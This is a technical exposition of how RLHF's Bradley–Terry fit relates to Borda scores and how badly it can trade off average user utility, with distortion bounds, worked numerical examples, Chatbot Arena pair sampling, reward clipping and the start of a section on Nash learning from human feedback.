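When no single reward function reproduces every win rate, the maximum likelihood fit is a compromise. It has a simple form if the reward model can give each response any score. Define the Borda score of x as

Borda(x) = Σ_y μ(y)·p(x beats y),

where a comparison of x with itself counts as half a win. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood maximizes

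Σ_x Σ_y μ(x)μ(y)·p(x beats y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero and dividing by μ(x) gives

Σ_y μ(y)·σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Borda(x).

The fitted rewards therefore predict each response's overall share of wins correctly, even if they predict individual pairs badly. The predicted share for response x is f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ_y μ(y)·σ(t − r(y)). Since f increases with t, a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

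Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for RLHF with uniformly drawn pairs. Halpern and colleagues give the proof above for any μ and note that the equation for the Borda score appeared in Ernst Zermelo's work before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses in the same way, by the ratio π/π_ref. The result can fail if the reward model is too limited. According to Halpern and colleagues, a linear reward model may even give a lower score to a response that every user prefers.

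Borda scores depend on μ because a response's share of wins depends on its opponents. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal-sized groups of users. The table rescales the example's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which makes β = 9.

| Response | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| x₃ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

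The best response, x₂, beats x₁ 50.2% of the time. But x₁ beats x₃ 57% of the time, while x₂ beats x₃ only 52% of the time. If μ produces x₃ 2% of the time and the other two equally often, x₂ has the highest fitted reward. If the share of x₃ rises to 4%, x₁ has the highest fitted reward. More comparisons would not change either result.

A developer could cause such a shift without noticing, for example by adding a paraphrase of x₃ to the pool of responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer must decide how similar two responses have to be to count as near-duplicates.

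Borda scores also favor compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative, so RLHF chooses them, even though long and short summaries each have an average utility one third higher.

Shirali and colleagues tested this on real opinions, using a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the responses to estimate rewards for three political groups. Under uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. The last answer had the highest average reward. A moderate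 change in μ also changed which answer had the highest Borda score. Realistic proportions of opinion can therefore produce these effects, but the researchers chose the question to show them, and they estimated the rewards with a choice model rather than measuring utility directly.

### RLHF's distortion without a KL constraint

Although μ can change which response RLHF chooses, it cannot make the choice arbitrarily bad. Let x̂ be the response with the highest Borda score and x_best the one with the highest average utility, and write U(μ) for the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Averaging the lemma over opponents gives

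Borda(x̂) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·U(x̂) − ℓ·U(μ)),

Borda(x_best) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓ·U(x_best) − L·U(μ)).

Borda scores average 1/2 under μ because each comparison has one winner and one loser. The highest score is therefore at least 1/2, and the first inequality gives U(μ) ≤ κ·U(x̂), which means RLHF achieves at least 1/κ of the utility of sampling from μ.

Since Borda(x̂) ≥ Borda(x_best), combining the two inequalities also gives

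ℓ·U(x_best) ≤ L·U(x̂) + (L − ℓ)·U(μ).

Dividing by ℓ and replacing U(μ) with its upper limit gives

U(x_best) ≤ κ·U(x̂) + (κ − 1)·κ·U(x̂) = κ²·U(x̂).

RLHF's distortion is therefore at most κ², which is of order β². This bound holds for every μ that gives each response some probability, because x̂ and x_best are both compared with responses drawn from μ. The extra factor of κ arises because the proof compares x̂ with x_best indirectly, through μ.

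Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for RLHF that approaches β as β grows. The table compares the bounds, and its third column applies to any method with one comparison per user.

| β | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | Any method, at least | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
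| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The lower bound for RLHF comes from a population in which the indirect comparison does real harm. The version below uses β = 4.6.

| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minority | 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Second minority | 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else | 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average | | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

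Here a beats b in half of their comparisons, while c beats b in very slightly more than half. If μ produces b more than about 98.5% of the time, comparisons with b decide the Borda scores, and RLHF chooses c, whose average utility is less than a third of a's. In direct comparisons, a beats c 50.7% of the time, but raters hardly ever see that pair. If μ produced all three responses equally often, RLHF would choose a.

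The upper bound assumes unlimited data. In the finite-sample version, the required number of comparisons grows at least as fast as 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response under μ. A poorly chosen μ can therefore require many more comparisons, even though it does not affect the result with unlimited data.

The developer must also draw the two responses in each pair independently. If a joint distribution ν selects the pairs, the equation linking fitted rewards to Borda scores no longer holds in this form, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded. They point out that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard has no KL penalty, so the unconstrained results are directly relevant. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, so a model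 could lead the ranking while being much less useful on average than another.

With a KL constraint, the κ² bound fails even for independent draws, and drawing the compared responses from a distribution μ that differs from the reference policy π_ref can make the distortion exponential in β.

### Comparable utilities, average utility and worst cases

An average over users makes sense only if a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. Comparisons cannot establish this, because a user with a utility gap of 0.5 and β = 9.2 makes exactly the same choices as one with a gap of 1 and β = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so they treat more consistent choices as evidence of stronger preferences. But some users may choose more consistently because they read more carefully, and they would then appear to have stronger preferences.

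Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the lower-bound example with ε = 0.01, suppose every response gave every user a basic benefit of 0.5. If we halve the original utilities to make room for this benefit and double β to 9.2, all choices remain the same. The average utilities become 0.511 and 0.505, and the ratio falls from 2.34 to 1.01. A distortion of 2.34 is a serious loss if the worst response is useless, but we can conclude little from it if even the worst response is valuable.

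Average utility has some theoretical support. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by John Harsanyi about social preferences that satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk and are indifferent whenever every individual is. Such a preference must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not require the weights to be equal, as an average does.

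Shirali and colleagues argue that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, up to an added constant, give a well-defined goal for preference data. Comparisons cannot detect a constant added to all of one group's rewards. Such a constant never changes which response has the highest average reward, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off group.

Even so, the response with the highest average utility can be hard to defend. In the example with ε = 0.1, 81% of users rank it last. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary but not sufficient. Wojtowicz and colleagues study who bears the losses and derive methods that maximize total utility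 while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

The model also assumes that raters are a random sample of users and answer honestly. The college chatbot's raters would not be a random sample if low-income students used the chatbot less often than they needed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the majority in the ε = 0.1 example chose as consistently as the minority does, a's win rate would fall from 50% to 19%, and RLHF would reject the best response.

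Distortion describes the worst-case population, and the populations in these proofs balance opposing groups almost perfectly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the case with a reference policy and conclude that RLHF does not usually fail just because users disagree. When one response is better for most users and by similar amounts, its win rates will normally show this, and RLHF will choose it. The bounds are most relevant to prompts on which a few users have much more at stake than the rest, as in the Pell Grant example.

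## A three-response example with exponential distortion

With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, whereas without one it is at most κ², which grows like β². Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential growth in their Theorem 6, using a population in which nearly everyone agrees on the best response, c, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The KL constraint therefore makes the trained policy put most of its probability on two other responses, a and b. Their fitted rewards depend almost entirely on how often each beats c.

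### The minority's vote against c

| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/β | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 5 with a minority of 2.5%, the average utilities are 0.195 for a, 0.025 for b and 0.975 for c. At β = 10 with a minority of 0.02%, they are about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b. The average utility of a is therefore 7.8 times that of b in the first case and about 500 times in the second.

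| | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a beats c | 3.00% | 0.0223% |
| b beats c | 3.14% | 0.0245% |
| a beats b | 71% | 73% |

In both cases b beats c slightly more often than a does. The majority's preference for a over b barely affects their comparisons with c, because they like c so much more than either that the logistic curve is nearly flat there. At β = 5, a majority user picks a over c 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. A minority user picks b over c 99% of the time and a over c 50% of the time, a difference of 49 points. Even at 2.5% of the population, the minority affects the difference between the two overall win rates more than the majority does.

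For b to come out ahead, the minority's share must exceed roughly 3.4·e^(−β). It also has to be of that order for the example to work, since b's average utility equals the minority's share. The ratio of a's utility to b's can then be of order e^β/β. (One copy of the paper's proof sketch prints the share as e^β, without the minus sign, which would make it larger than 1. The full proof has 10/(10 + e^β).)

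### How often raters must see c

Fitted rewards follow Borda scores, so b gets a higher reward than a if it wins a larger share of its comparisons overall. When μ produces a and b equally often, the difference in their Borda scores is

μ(c)·(p(b beats c) − p(a beats c)) − μ(a)·(2p(a beats b) − 1).

The first term favors b and the second favors a. At β = 5 the terms are 0.00132·μ(c) and 0.426·μ(a), so μ must produce c more than about 320 times as often as a for the first term to be larger. A larger minority makes this required ratio much smaller, but it also makes b more useful and so the mistake less serious. The table includes the minority shares from the full proof, which are 6.3% at β = 5 and 0.045% at β = 10.

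| β | Minority | a's average utility divided by b's | How many times as often μ must produce c as a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.8 | 320 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 500 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 220 | 3,100 |

The required imbalance grows roughly like e^β, as the loss does, so the comparison distribution has to become more extreme as β increases. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a fixed dataset on which RLHF gets exponentially worse as users become more consistent.

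The imbalance can arise even when μ is uniform, as it is in the full proof. There, c stands for at least 4e^β separate responses that every user values equally, or about 600 at β = 5. By the calculation above, 19 copies would be enough at β = 5 with a 6.3% minority. A developer who samples evenly from a pool could create the same imbalance if the pool contains many good responses from strong models and only a few of the kind that the reference policy writes.

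More comparisons from the same μ do not correct the order of a and b, since all these figures already assume unlimited data, and they can make RLHF more likely to get it wrong. With a 2.5% minority at β = 5, a developer would need about 136,000 comparisons of each response with c for the difference between 3.14% and 3.00% to be twice its standard error. With far fewer, RLHF would rank a above b about half the time by chance, but with enough it would reliably rank b first.

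Direct comparisons of a with b are far more informative, because a wins 71% of them. If the developer can choose the pairs, one such comparison for every 320 comparisons of each response with c is enough to reverse the order. However, it is hard for the developer to know that this is the pair to choose.

### What the KL budget leaves within reach

The reference policy gives a and b almost half the probability each and c almost none. In the proof sketch the KL budget τ is log 2, which is what it costs to move from an even split between a and b to either one alone. (The full proof uses a budget of 1, which leaves some slack.)

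That budget buys very little of c. For a given π(c), the divergence is smallest when a and b share the rest equally, and t·log t is never below −1/e, so every policy within the budget satisfies

π(c) ≤ (log 2 + 2/e)/log(1/π_ref(c)).

As π_ref(c) approaches zero, the largest probability that any allowed policy can give to c also approaches zero. The best allowed policy then puts nearly all its probability on a, while RLHF puts nearly all of it on b because b has a higher fitted reward than a. The ratio of the best policy's average utility to RLHF's approaches 7.8 at β = 5 and 500 at β = 10. DPO with an unrestricted policy class learns the same rewards and fails in the same way.

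"Approaches zero" is a strong condition here. If raters compare a and b so rarely that those comparisons hardly affect the fit, the fitted rewards at β = 5 with a 2.5% minority are 0 for c, −3.43 for b and −3.47 for a. Moving one percentage point of probability from b to c therefore raises the learned reward 77 times as much as moving it from a to b. RLHF moves probability to c first, even when this uses much of its KL budget, and c is in fact the best response.

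The next table shows how much this weakens the result when β = 5 and the budget is log 2. Each entry is the highest allowed average utility divided by the average utility RLHF achieves.

| π_ref(c) | Minority of 2.5% | Minority of 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10^(−20) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 10^(−77) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Limit as π_ref(c) approaches 0 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

With the smaller minority, RLHF puts 90% of its probability on b only when π_ref(c) falls to about 10^(−77). If the reference policy produces c once in a million responses, RLHF loses about a fifth of the achievable utility. At that same frequency, the loss is greater with the larger minority, even though its limiting loss is smaller, because b's lead over a in fitted reward is about eight times as large.

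A language model can easily assign a particular response of a few hundred words a probability below 10^(−77). But c has to stand for every response that users would find about equally good, and a reference policy that gives this whole group a probability of 10^(−77) cannot answer well. The realistic version of the example is a weak model trained on comparisons that mostly involve answers far beyond its ability. The table suggests that such a model could lose a factor of two or three at β = 5 if a minority with the right preferences exists.

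Gölz and colleagues note that their proof needs μ to differ greatly from π_ref, and they leave open the case where the two are equal. Oko and colleagues later showed that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and disappears when the distributions match.

### The same comparisons without a KL constraint

If there were no limit on how far the trained policy could move from π_ref, the same comparisons would do no harm. At β = 5, raters prefer c to each of the other responses about 97% of the time, so c has the highest fitted reward, and it also has the highest average utility. RLHF would still rank b above a, but this would only swap second and third place.

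The κ² bound gives a similar guarantee in general. It equals 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10, less than the limiting losses of 7.8 and 500 under the KL constraint. The proof of the bound relies on the chosen response having a Borda score of at least 1/2. It does not apply under the constraint, where the best Borda score among the available responses is about 3%.

What remains is the inequality from the second half of that proof, which holds for any response whose Borda score is at least a's:

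ℓ·U(a) ≤ L·U(b) + (L − ℓ)·U(μ).

Since μ nearly always produces c, U(μ) is about 0.975. At β = 5, the inequality then gives only U(a) ≤ 1.56, which holds for every response because utilities never exceed 1. The better the responses that dominate the comparisons, the harder it is to tell two poor responses apart by their Borda scores.

### Correlated pairs and unbounded distortion

So far the developer has drawn the two responses in a pair independently. If the developer instead draws pairs from a joint distribution ν, RLHF can fail even when the KL constraint plays no part. By Theorem 9 of the same paper, for every β > 0, some choices of population and ν make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large.

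The proof, in the paper's Appendix F, builds a sequence of responses in which each one beats the one before it while average utility keeps falling. There are three equally large groups of users, and the first response gives every group a utility of 1/3. To construct the next response, take the group that values the current one most, at utility v, and reduce its utility to zero. Then raise the utility of each of the other two groups by

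v/2 − (1/β)·log(1 + tanh³(βv/4)).

Each of these groups gains slightly less than half of what the first group loses, so the average falls. But two groups out of three prefer the new response, and the third group's larger loss counts for less than its full size because the logistic curve flattens. The formula keeps the gains just large enough for the new response to win more than half of its comparisons with the old one. For β = 5, it gives these values:

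| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| a₃ | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| a₄ | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |
| a₁₄ | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.142 | 50.7% |

Now let ν choose neighbors in the sequence almost every time, with equal probability for each neighboring pair, and all other pairs only very rarely. A chain of pairs has no loops, so one set of rewards can reproduce every neighboring win rate almost exactly:

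r(a_(t+1)) − r(a_t) ≈ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which a_(t+1) beats a_t.

These differences are all positive, so the last response gets the highest reward. The reference policy is uniform over m responses and the budget is log m, which allows any policy. RLHF therefore always returns the last response, which is the worst in the sequence.

With 14 responses the loss is a factor of 2.4. All three groups prefer a₁ to a₁₄, and a₁ would win 71% of direct comparisons with a₁₄, but raters hardly ever see that pair. For long sequences the loss grows in proportion to β√m. At β = 5, it takes about 220 responses to reach a factor of 10 and about 22,000 to reach a factor of 100. The loss is therefore unbounded, but it grows slowly, and only if the preferences rotate among the groups in just the right way at every step.

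The mismatch measure B would not detect this problem. Under ν, each response appears in nearly the same number of comparisons, except the first and last, which appear half as often. B computed from these frequencies is at most about log 2. A developer could match how often each response occurs under π_ref almost perfectly and still get an arbitrarily bad policy, because the problem comes from how the responses are paired. A similar chain could arise if a developer trained in rounds and always asked raters to compare the newest model's responses with those of the previous round.

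### Leaderboards that choose their pairs

Theorem 9 is why Gölz and colleagues worry about Chatbot Arena showing new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open whether this has distorted the ranking.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, says it shows new models more often to collect data on them faster, and top-voted models more often to give users better comparisons. The platform's original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), tested a rule that picks pairs adaptively, which needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairs. But the paper simulated those votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. When a single Bradley–Terry model describes all the votes, the choice of pairs affects only the speed of learning, so the test could not have revealed the problem that Theorem 9 describes.

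Real votes do not fit a single Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores predicted, compared with 1.12 times for two models from the same lab. The paper attributes this to users judging near-copies on the few details in which they differ. A leaderboard that often paired a new version with its predecessor could therefore exaggerate the gap between them. This effect is much milder than the construction in Theorem 9, which needs new models to win head-to-head while becoming less useful on average. The study does not report such a pattern.

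A leaderboard can also correct for its choice of pairs. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now typically samples public models uniformly, with some adjustments, and reweights votes in the regression so that scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities are. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that corrections of this kind estimate the Bradley–Terry model that would fit best if every pair were compared equally often.

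Weighting every pair equally would rule out the failure in Theorem 9. It gives the same ranking as independent draws from a uniform μ, so the κ² bound applies again. The top model could still be less useful than another by up to a factor of κ², because equal weighting removes the effect of sampling but not of disagreement among users.

But reweighting cannot replace votes that nobody cast. Arena retires models that providers have withdrawn or replaced, so a current model may never have been compared with one from two years earlier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not require every pair to be compared, because it assumes transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. In the sequence above, every comparison in the chain is correct, but that conclusion is false. Scores that compare models across several generations rely more on this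 assumption than scores for models that users can still vote on side by side.

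## Distortion when comparisons come from the reference policy

Oko and colleagues trace the exponential loss in the three-response example to the mismatch between the comparison distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which means that the developer truncates the fitted rewards to a limited range before optimizing the policy. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularization, the distortion is

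Θ̃(βB),

so the upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. If μ = π_ref, the distortion is O(β).

The matched result also requires that the developer draw both responses in each pair independently from π_ref, that β be at least 1, and that the number of comparisons be unlimited (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*). No method with one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below κ, which is about β/2 for large β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Because of this lower bound, βB cannot be the right formula when B is close to zero.

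Because B is a logarithm, mismatch increases the loss here much less than it increases the estimation bounds, which can grow by a factor of up to e^B. If μ produces some response 10,000 times as often as π_ref does, rather than 100 times, B only doubles. But the loss of order βB remains even with unlimited data.

### The three-response example with matched distributions

Suppose raters from the earlier population, with β = 5 and a minority of 2.5%, now compare samples from the reference policy π_ref. This policy still produces a and b almost half the time each and c almost never, so nearly every informative comparison is between a and b, and a wins 71% of them.

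| | Comparisons mostly involve c | Comparisons come from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward of a, relative to c | −3.47 | −3.09 |
| Fitted reward of b, relative to c | −3.43 | −4.00 |
| Loss factor at π_ref(c) = 10^(−6) | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Loss factor as π_ref(c) approaches 0 | 7.8 | 1 |

The loss factor is the highest average utility achievable within a KL budget of log 2, divided by the average utility that RLHF achieves. With matched comparisons, a leads b by 0.91, and RLHF chooses almost the same policy as a developer who knew the utilities would. The minority's votes against c no longer matter, because raters hardly ever see c.

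The correct order is also much easier to learn. About 20 comparisons of a with b put a's win rate two standard errors above one half. However, if π_ref(c) is one in a million, a million comparisons would include c only about twice, so its fitted reward could be far off. The table doesn't show this problem because it assumes unlimited data.

### Why matching helps

The linearization lemma is enough to prove part of the result. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor that increases with the fitted reward, and fitted rewards follow Borda scores. The trained policy π therefore has at least as high an average Borda score as π_ref. If μ = π_ref, the average Borda score of π_ref is exactly 1/2, so averaging the lemma over responses gives

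0 ≤ E_π[Borda(x)] − 1/2 ≤ β(L·U(π) − ℓ·U(π_ref)).

So U(π) ≥ U(π_ref)/κ. With matched comparisons, RLHF keeps at least 1/κ of the reference policy's average utility, however weak the KL penalty is. Clipping does not affect this argument, since it never reverses the order of two rewards. In the mismatched example, the argument fails at its first step because the average Borda score of π_ref is only about 3%.

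The next step compares π with π_best, the allowed policy with the highest average utility. Suppose for now that π has at least as high an average Borda score as π_best. For a random user, let s be the utility of a response from π_best, t that of a response from π, and v that of a response from μ. The slope of σ is never more than L, so

E[σ(β(s − v))] ≤ E[σ(β(t − v))] ≤ E[σ(−βv)] + βL·U(π).

The difference σ(β(s − v)) − σ(−βv) is never negative. When s ≥ v, it is at least βℓs, because for a given s it is smallest at v = 0 and v = s, where it equals σ(βs) − 1/2. The cases with s ≥ v therefore contribute at most κ·U(π) to the average of s. In all other cases s is below v, so they contribute at most U(μ), which is at most κ·U(π) by the first step. Together,

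U(π_best) ≤ 2κ·U(π).

For large β, 2κ is close to β, so this bound has the same order as Oko and colleagues' result. Without a KL constraint, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda score, and the argument then works for any μ. The 2κ bound improves on the earlier κ² bound once β exceeds about 3.8. At β = 10, it lowers the upper bound from 25 to 10, compared with a lower bound of 8.03.

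The argument has a gap when there is a KL constraint. RLHF maximizes the average fitted reward, and a policy can do that without having a higher average Borda score than π_best, because the fitted reward always increases with the Borda score but not in proportion to it.

### What reward clipping changes

The example below uses β = 10, a KL budget of 1 and comparisons drawn from π_ref. Nobody values the ordinary response, half of users give the divisive response a utility of 1, and all users give the popular response a utility of 1. In the last column, rewards are capped at 2 above the ordinary response's reward.

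| Response | Average utility | π_ref | Fitted reward | RLHF without clipping | RLHF with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.779 |
| Divisive | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.026 | 0.221 |
| Popular | 1 | 10^(−12) | 8.1 | 0.040 | < 0.001 |
| Average utility of the policy | | 0.0005 | | 0.053 | 0.11 |

The popular response is twice as useful as the divisive one, but its fitted reward is more than seven times as high. RLHF therefore uses most of its KL budget to raise the popular response's probability from almost zero to only 4%. Clipping reduces the popular response's reward to less than twice the divisive one's. The resulting policy is nearly the best that the KL budget allows, and its average utility is twice that of the policy trained without clipping.

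Clipping also removes information, because all responses above the limit get the same reward. With a limit of 1 in this example, the popular and divisive responses would get the same reward, even though the popular one is better.

The assumption is realistic in that developers already clip rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping and rescaling among existing measures against policies that exploit mistakes in the reward model. But a limit chosen for that purpose may not be the one the theorem requires.

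### How the bound fits with the exponential example

There is no conflict in the limiting case of the earlier example, because B and βB both grow without limit as π_ref(c) approaches zero while μ(c) stays close to 1.

However, the size of B does not fully explain the loss, because without clipping the loss becomes exponential in β while B is only of order β². For example, suppose that β = 20, the KL budget is log 2, the minority share is the one in Gölz and colleagues' full proof, and comparisons almost always involve c. If π_ref(c) = e^(−1000), then B is 1,000 and βB is 20,000, but RLHF loses a factor of about 2.4 million. As β increases further, βB only has to grow like β³, while the loss grows like e^β/β, and logarithmic factors cannot make up that difference.

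Either clipping or the choice of KL regime must therefore exclude this case. Oko and colleagues' abstract gives neither the clipping range nor the representative regime, so it is unclear which of the two excludes it.

Clipping alone could be enough. At β = 20, the fitted rewards of a and b are both more than 17 below c's, and b's is only 0.35 higher than a's. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the policy responds strongly to reward, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability, as it does here. If the developer raised every reward more than 17 below c's to exactly 17 below, a and b would tie, and RLHF would keep them equally likely and lose at most a factor of two.

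### Estimating B for a language model

B depends on the response with the most extreme density ratio, so a sample of responses can show that B is large but not that it is small. When B is computed over individual responses, it will usually be very large, since an average log ratio of 0.05 per token adds up to 20 over 400 tokens, which is a density ratio of e^20, or about 500 million.

If each user values all the responses in a group equally, those responses have the same fitted reward, and RLHF multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The analysis can then treat each group as a single response, so B only has to bound the log ratios of the groups' total probabilities. These log ratios are never more extreme than the most extreme log ratio for an individual response.

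A developer could sort samples from the comparison data and from π_ref into groups and compare how often each group appears. Suppose a certain kind of expert answer makes up 5% of the comparison data but never appears in 10,000 samples from π_ref. Then, with 95% confidence, π_ref produces that kind of answer less than about 0.03% of the time, so B is at least about 5. The samples set no upper limit on B. The result also depends on how the developer groups the answers, since a group that combines good and bad answers can hide a mismatch that affects users.

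If a share w of the responses that raters see comes from π_ref, then μ(x) ≥ w·π_ref(x), so log(π_ref(x)/μ(x)) is at most log(1/w), or about 3 when w = 5%. The opposite ratio, μ(x)/π_ref(x), still has no limit, because other models in the pool may produce responses that π_ref almost never does. It is unclear from the abstract whether B bounds one of these ratios or both.

In the three-response example with β = 5 and a 2.5% minority, limiting the first ratio is enough to correct the order of a and b. With unlimited data, a gets the higher reward once π_ref supplies more than about 0.6% of the responses in the pool. Adding some of the reference model's responses is therefore a sensible precaution even when most comparisons come from elsewhere. With few comparisons, though, a share that small would produce almost no direct comparisons of a with b.

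### Does disagreement alone break RLHF?

Oko and colleagues conclude that disagreement does not usually break RLHF. They explain in a summary for general readers that RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model when the distributions match, and that a mismatch causes moderate loss unless it is extreme.

This convincingly answers the exponential result, because disagreement no longer causes an exponential loss when the comparisons come from the reference policy. But "nearly as useful" overstates an O(β) bound. At β = 10, no method with one comparison per user can rule out a fivefold loss, even when μ = π_ref.

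Several comparisons from each user could reveal more, but existing datasets contain few per user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

"Usually" is an empirical claim, so worst-case bounds can't confirm or refute it. Brodkey and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training data. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, so β was infinite and the worst-case theory gave no guarantee. The reference policy and the choice of pairs were both uniform. They trained one policy for everyone with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses win rates instead of learned rewards.

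For the worst-off of six overlapping groups, the best allowed policy had on average 1.28 times the utility of the trained one. One of the six groups was the whole population, so the average loss for all users was no larger than this. The effect of real disagreement was therefore far from the worst case, at least for four coffees and a method other than RLHF. Even so, training raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off than under the untrained reference policy, which can happen even when a guarantee about the average user holds.

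The theory also treats one prompt at a time. In practice, a single KL weight applies to all prompts, so RLHF changes the policy most on prompts where the fitted rewards differ most between responses. As in the clipping example, these rewards exaggerate the importance of choices on which everyone agrees. RLHF could therefore use most of its KL divergence on uncontroversial prompts, even if better answers to divisive prompts would add more utility. The reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so it may not be able to give every response the score that the theory assumes.

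Real datasets, including HelpSteer3 and Olmo 3's, often violate another condition, that pairs be sampled independently. A small B is reassuring only if the developer drew the pairs independently, as the earlier chain of responses showed.

The guarantee is relative to the best policy within the KL budget. If π_ref almost never gives a good answer, both the trained policy and the best allowed one may be poor, and their ratio can still be close to 1. Raters would also rarely see good answers in matched comparisons, so the data would contain little information about them. A developer who wants to move the model towards such answers may have to accept some mismatch or train in rounds. In each round, the latest policy would generate the comparisons and serve as the new reference. This keeps B at zero in each round, but the guarantee applies to each round separately, not to the whole sequence.

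## Choosing policies by win rate instead of learned reward

RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion when raters compare samples from π_ref, but a developer who reuses old comparisons cannot rely on this. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the best possible distortion guarantee for any comparison distribution. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, and it doesn't use a reward model.

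*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the method for language models. The developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts how often users prefer one to the other. Training then becomes a game between two players, who each choose a policy within the KL budget τ of π_ref. If the players choose π₁ and π₂, the first player's payoff is

V(π₁, π₂) = E[p(x beats y)] − 1/2, with x drawn from π₁ and y from π₂,

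and the second player's payoff is −V(π₁, π₂). NLHF returns the policy with the best worst-case payoff:

π_NLHF = argmax over π₁ of the minimum over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂).

Without a KL limit, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one reason to use a game is that a single reward function cannot describe cyclic preferences. Suppose three equally large groups give responses a, b and c the utilities (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1). At β = 4.6, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 61% of the time. Every response loses to another one, so NLHF without a KL limit gives each of them a third of the time.

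### Why a tie is enough

The players choose from the same set of policies, and V(π₁, π₂) = −V(π₂, π₁). Since this set is closed and convex, the minimax theorem implies that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. By symmetry, the two values are also negatives of each other, so both are zero. The NLHF policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every allowed policy.

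One of those policies is π_best, which has the highest average utility. The developer doesn't know which policy that is, but NLHF at least ties with it anyway. The linearization lemma turns the tie into a bound on utility:

0 ≤ V(π_NLHF, π_best) ≤ β(L·U(π_NLHF) − ℓ·U(π_best)).

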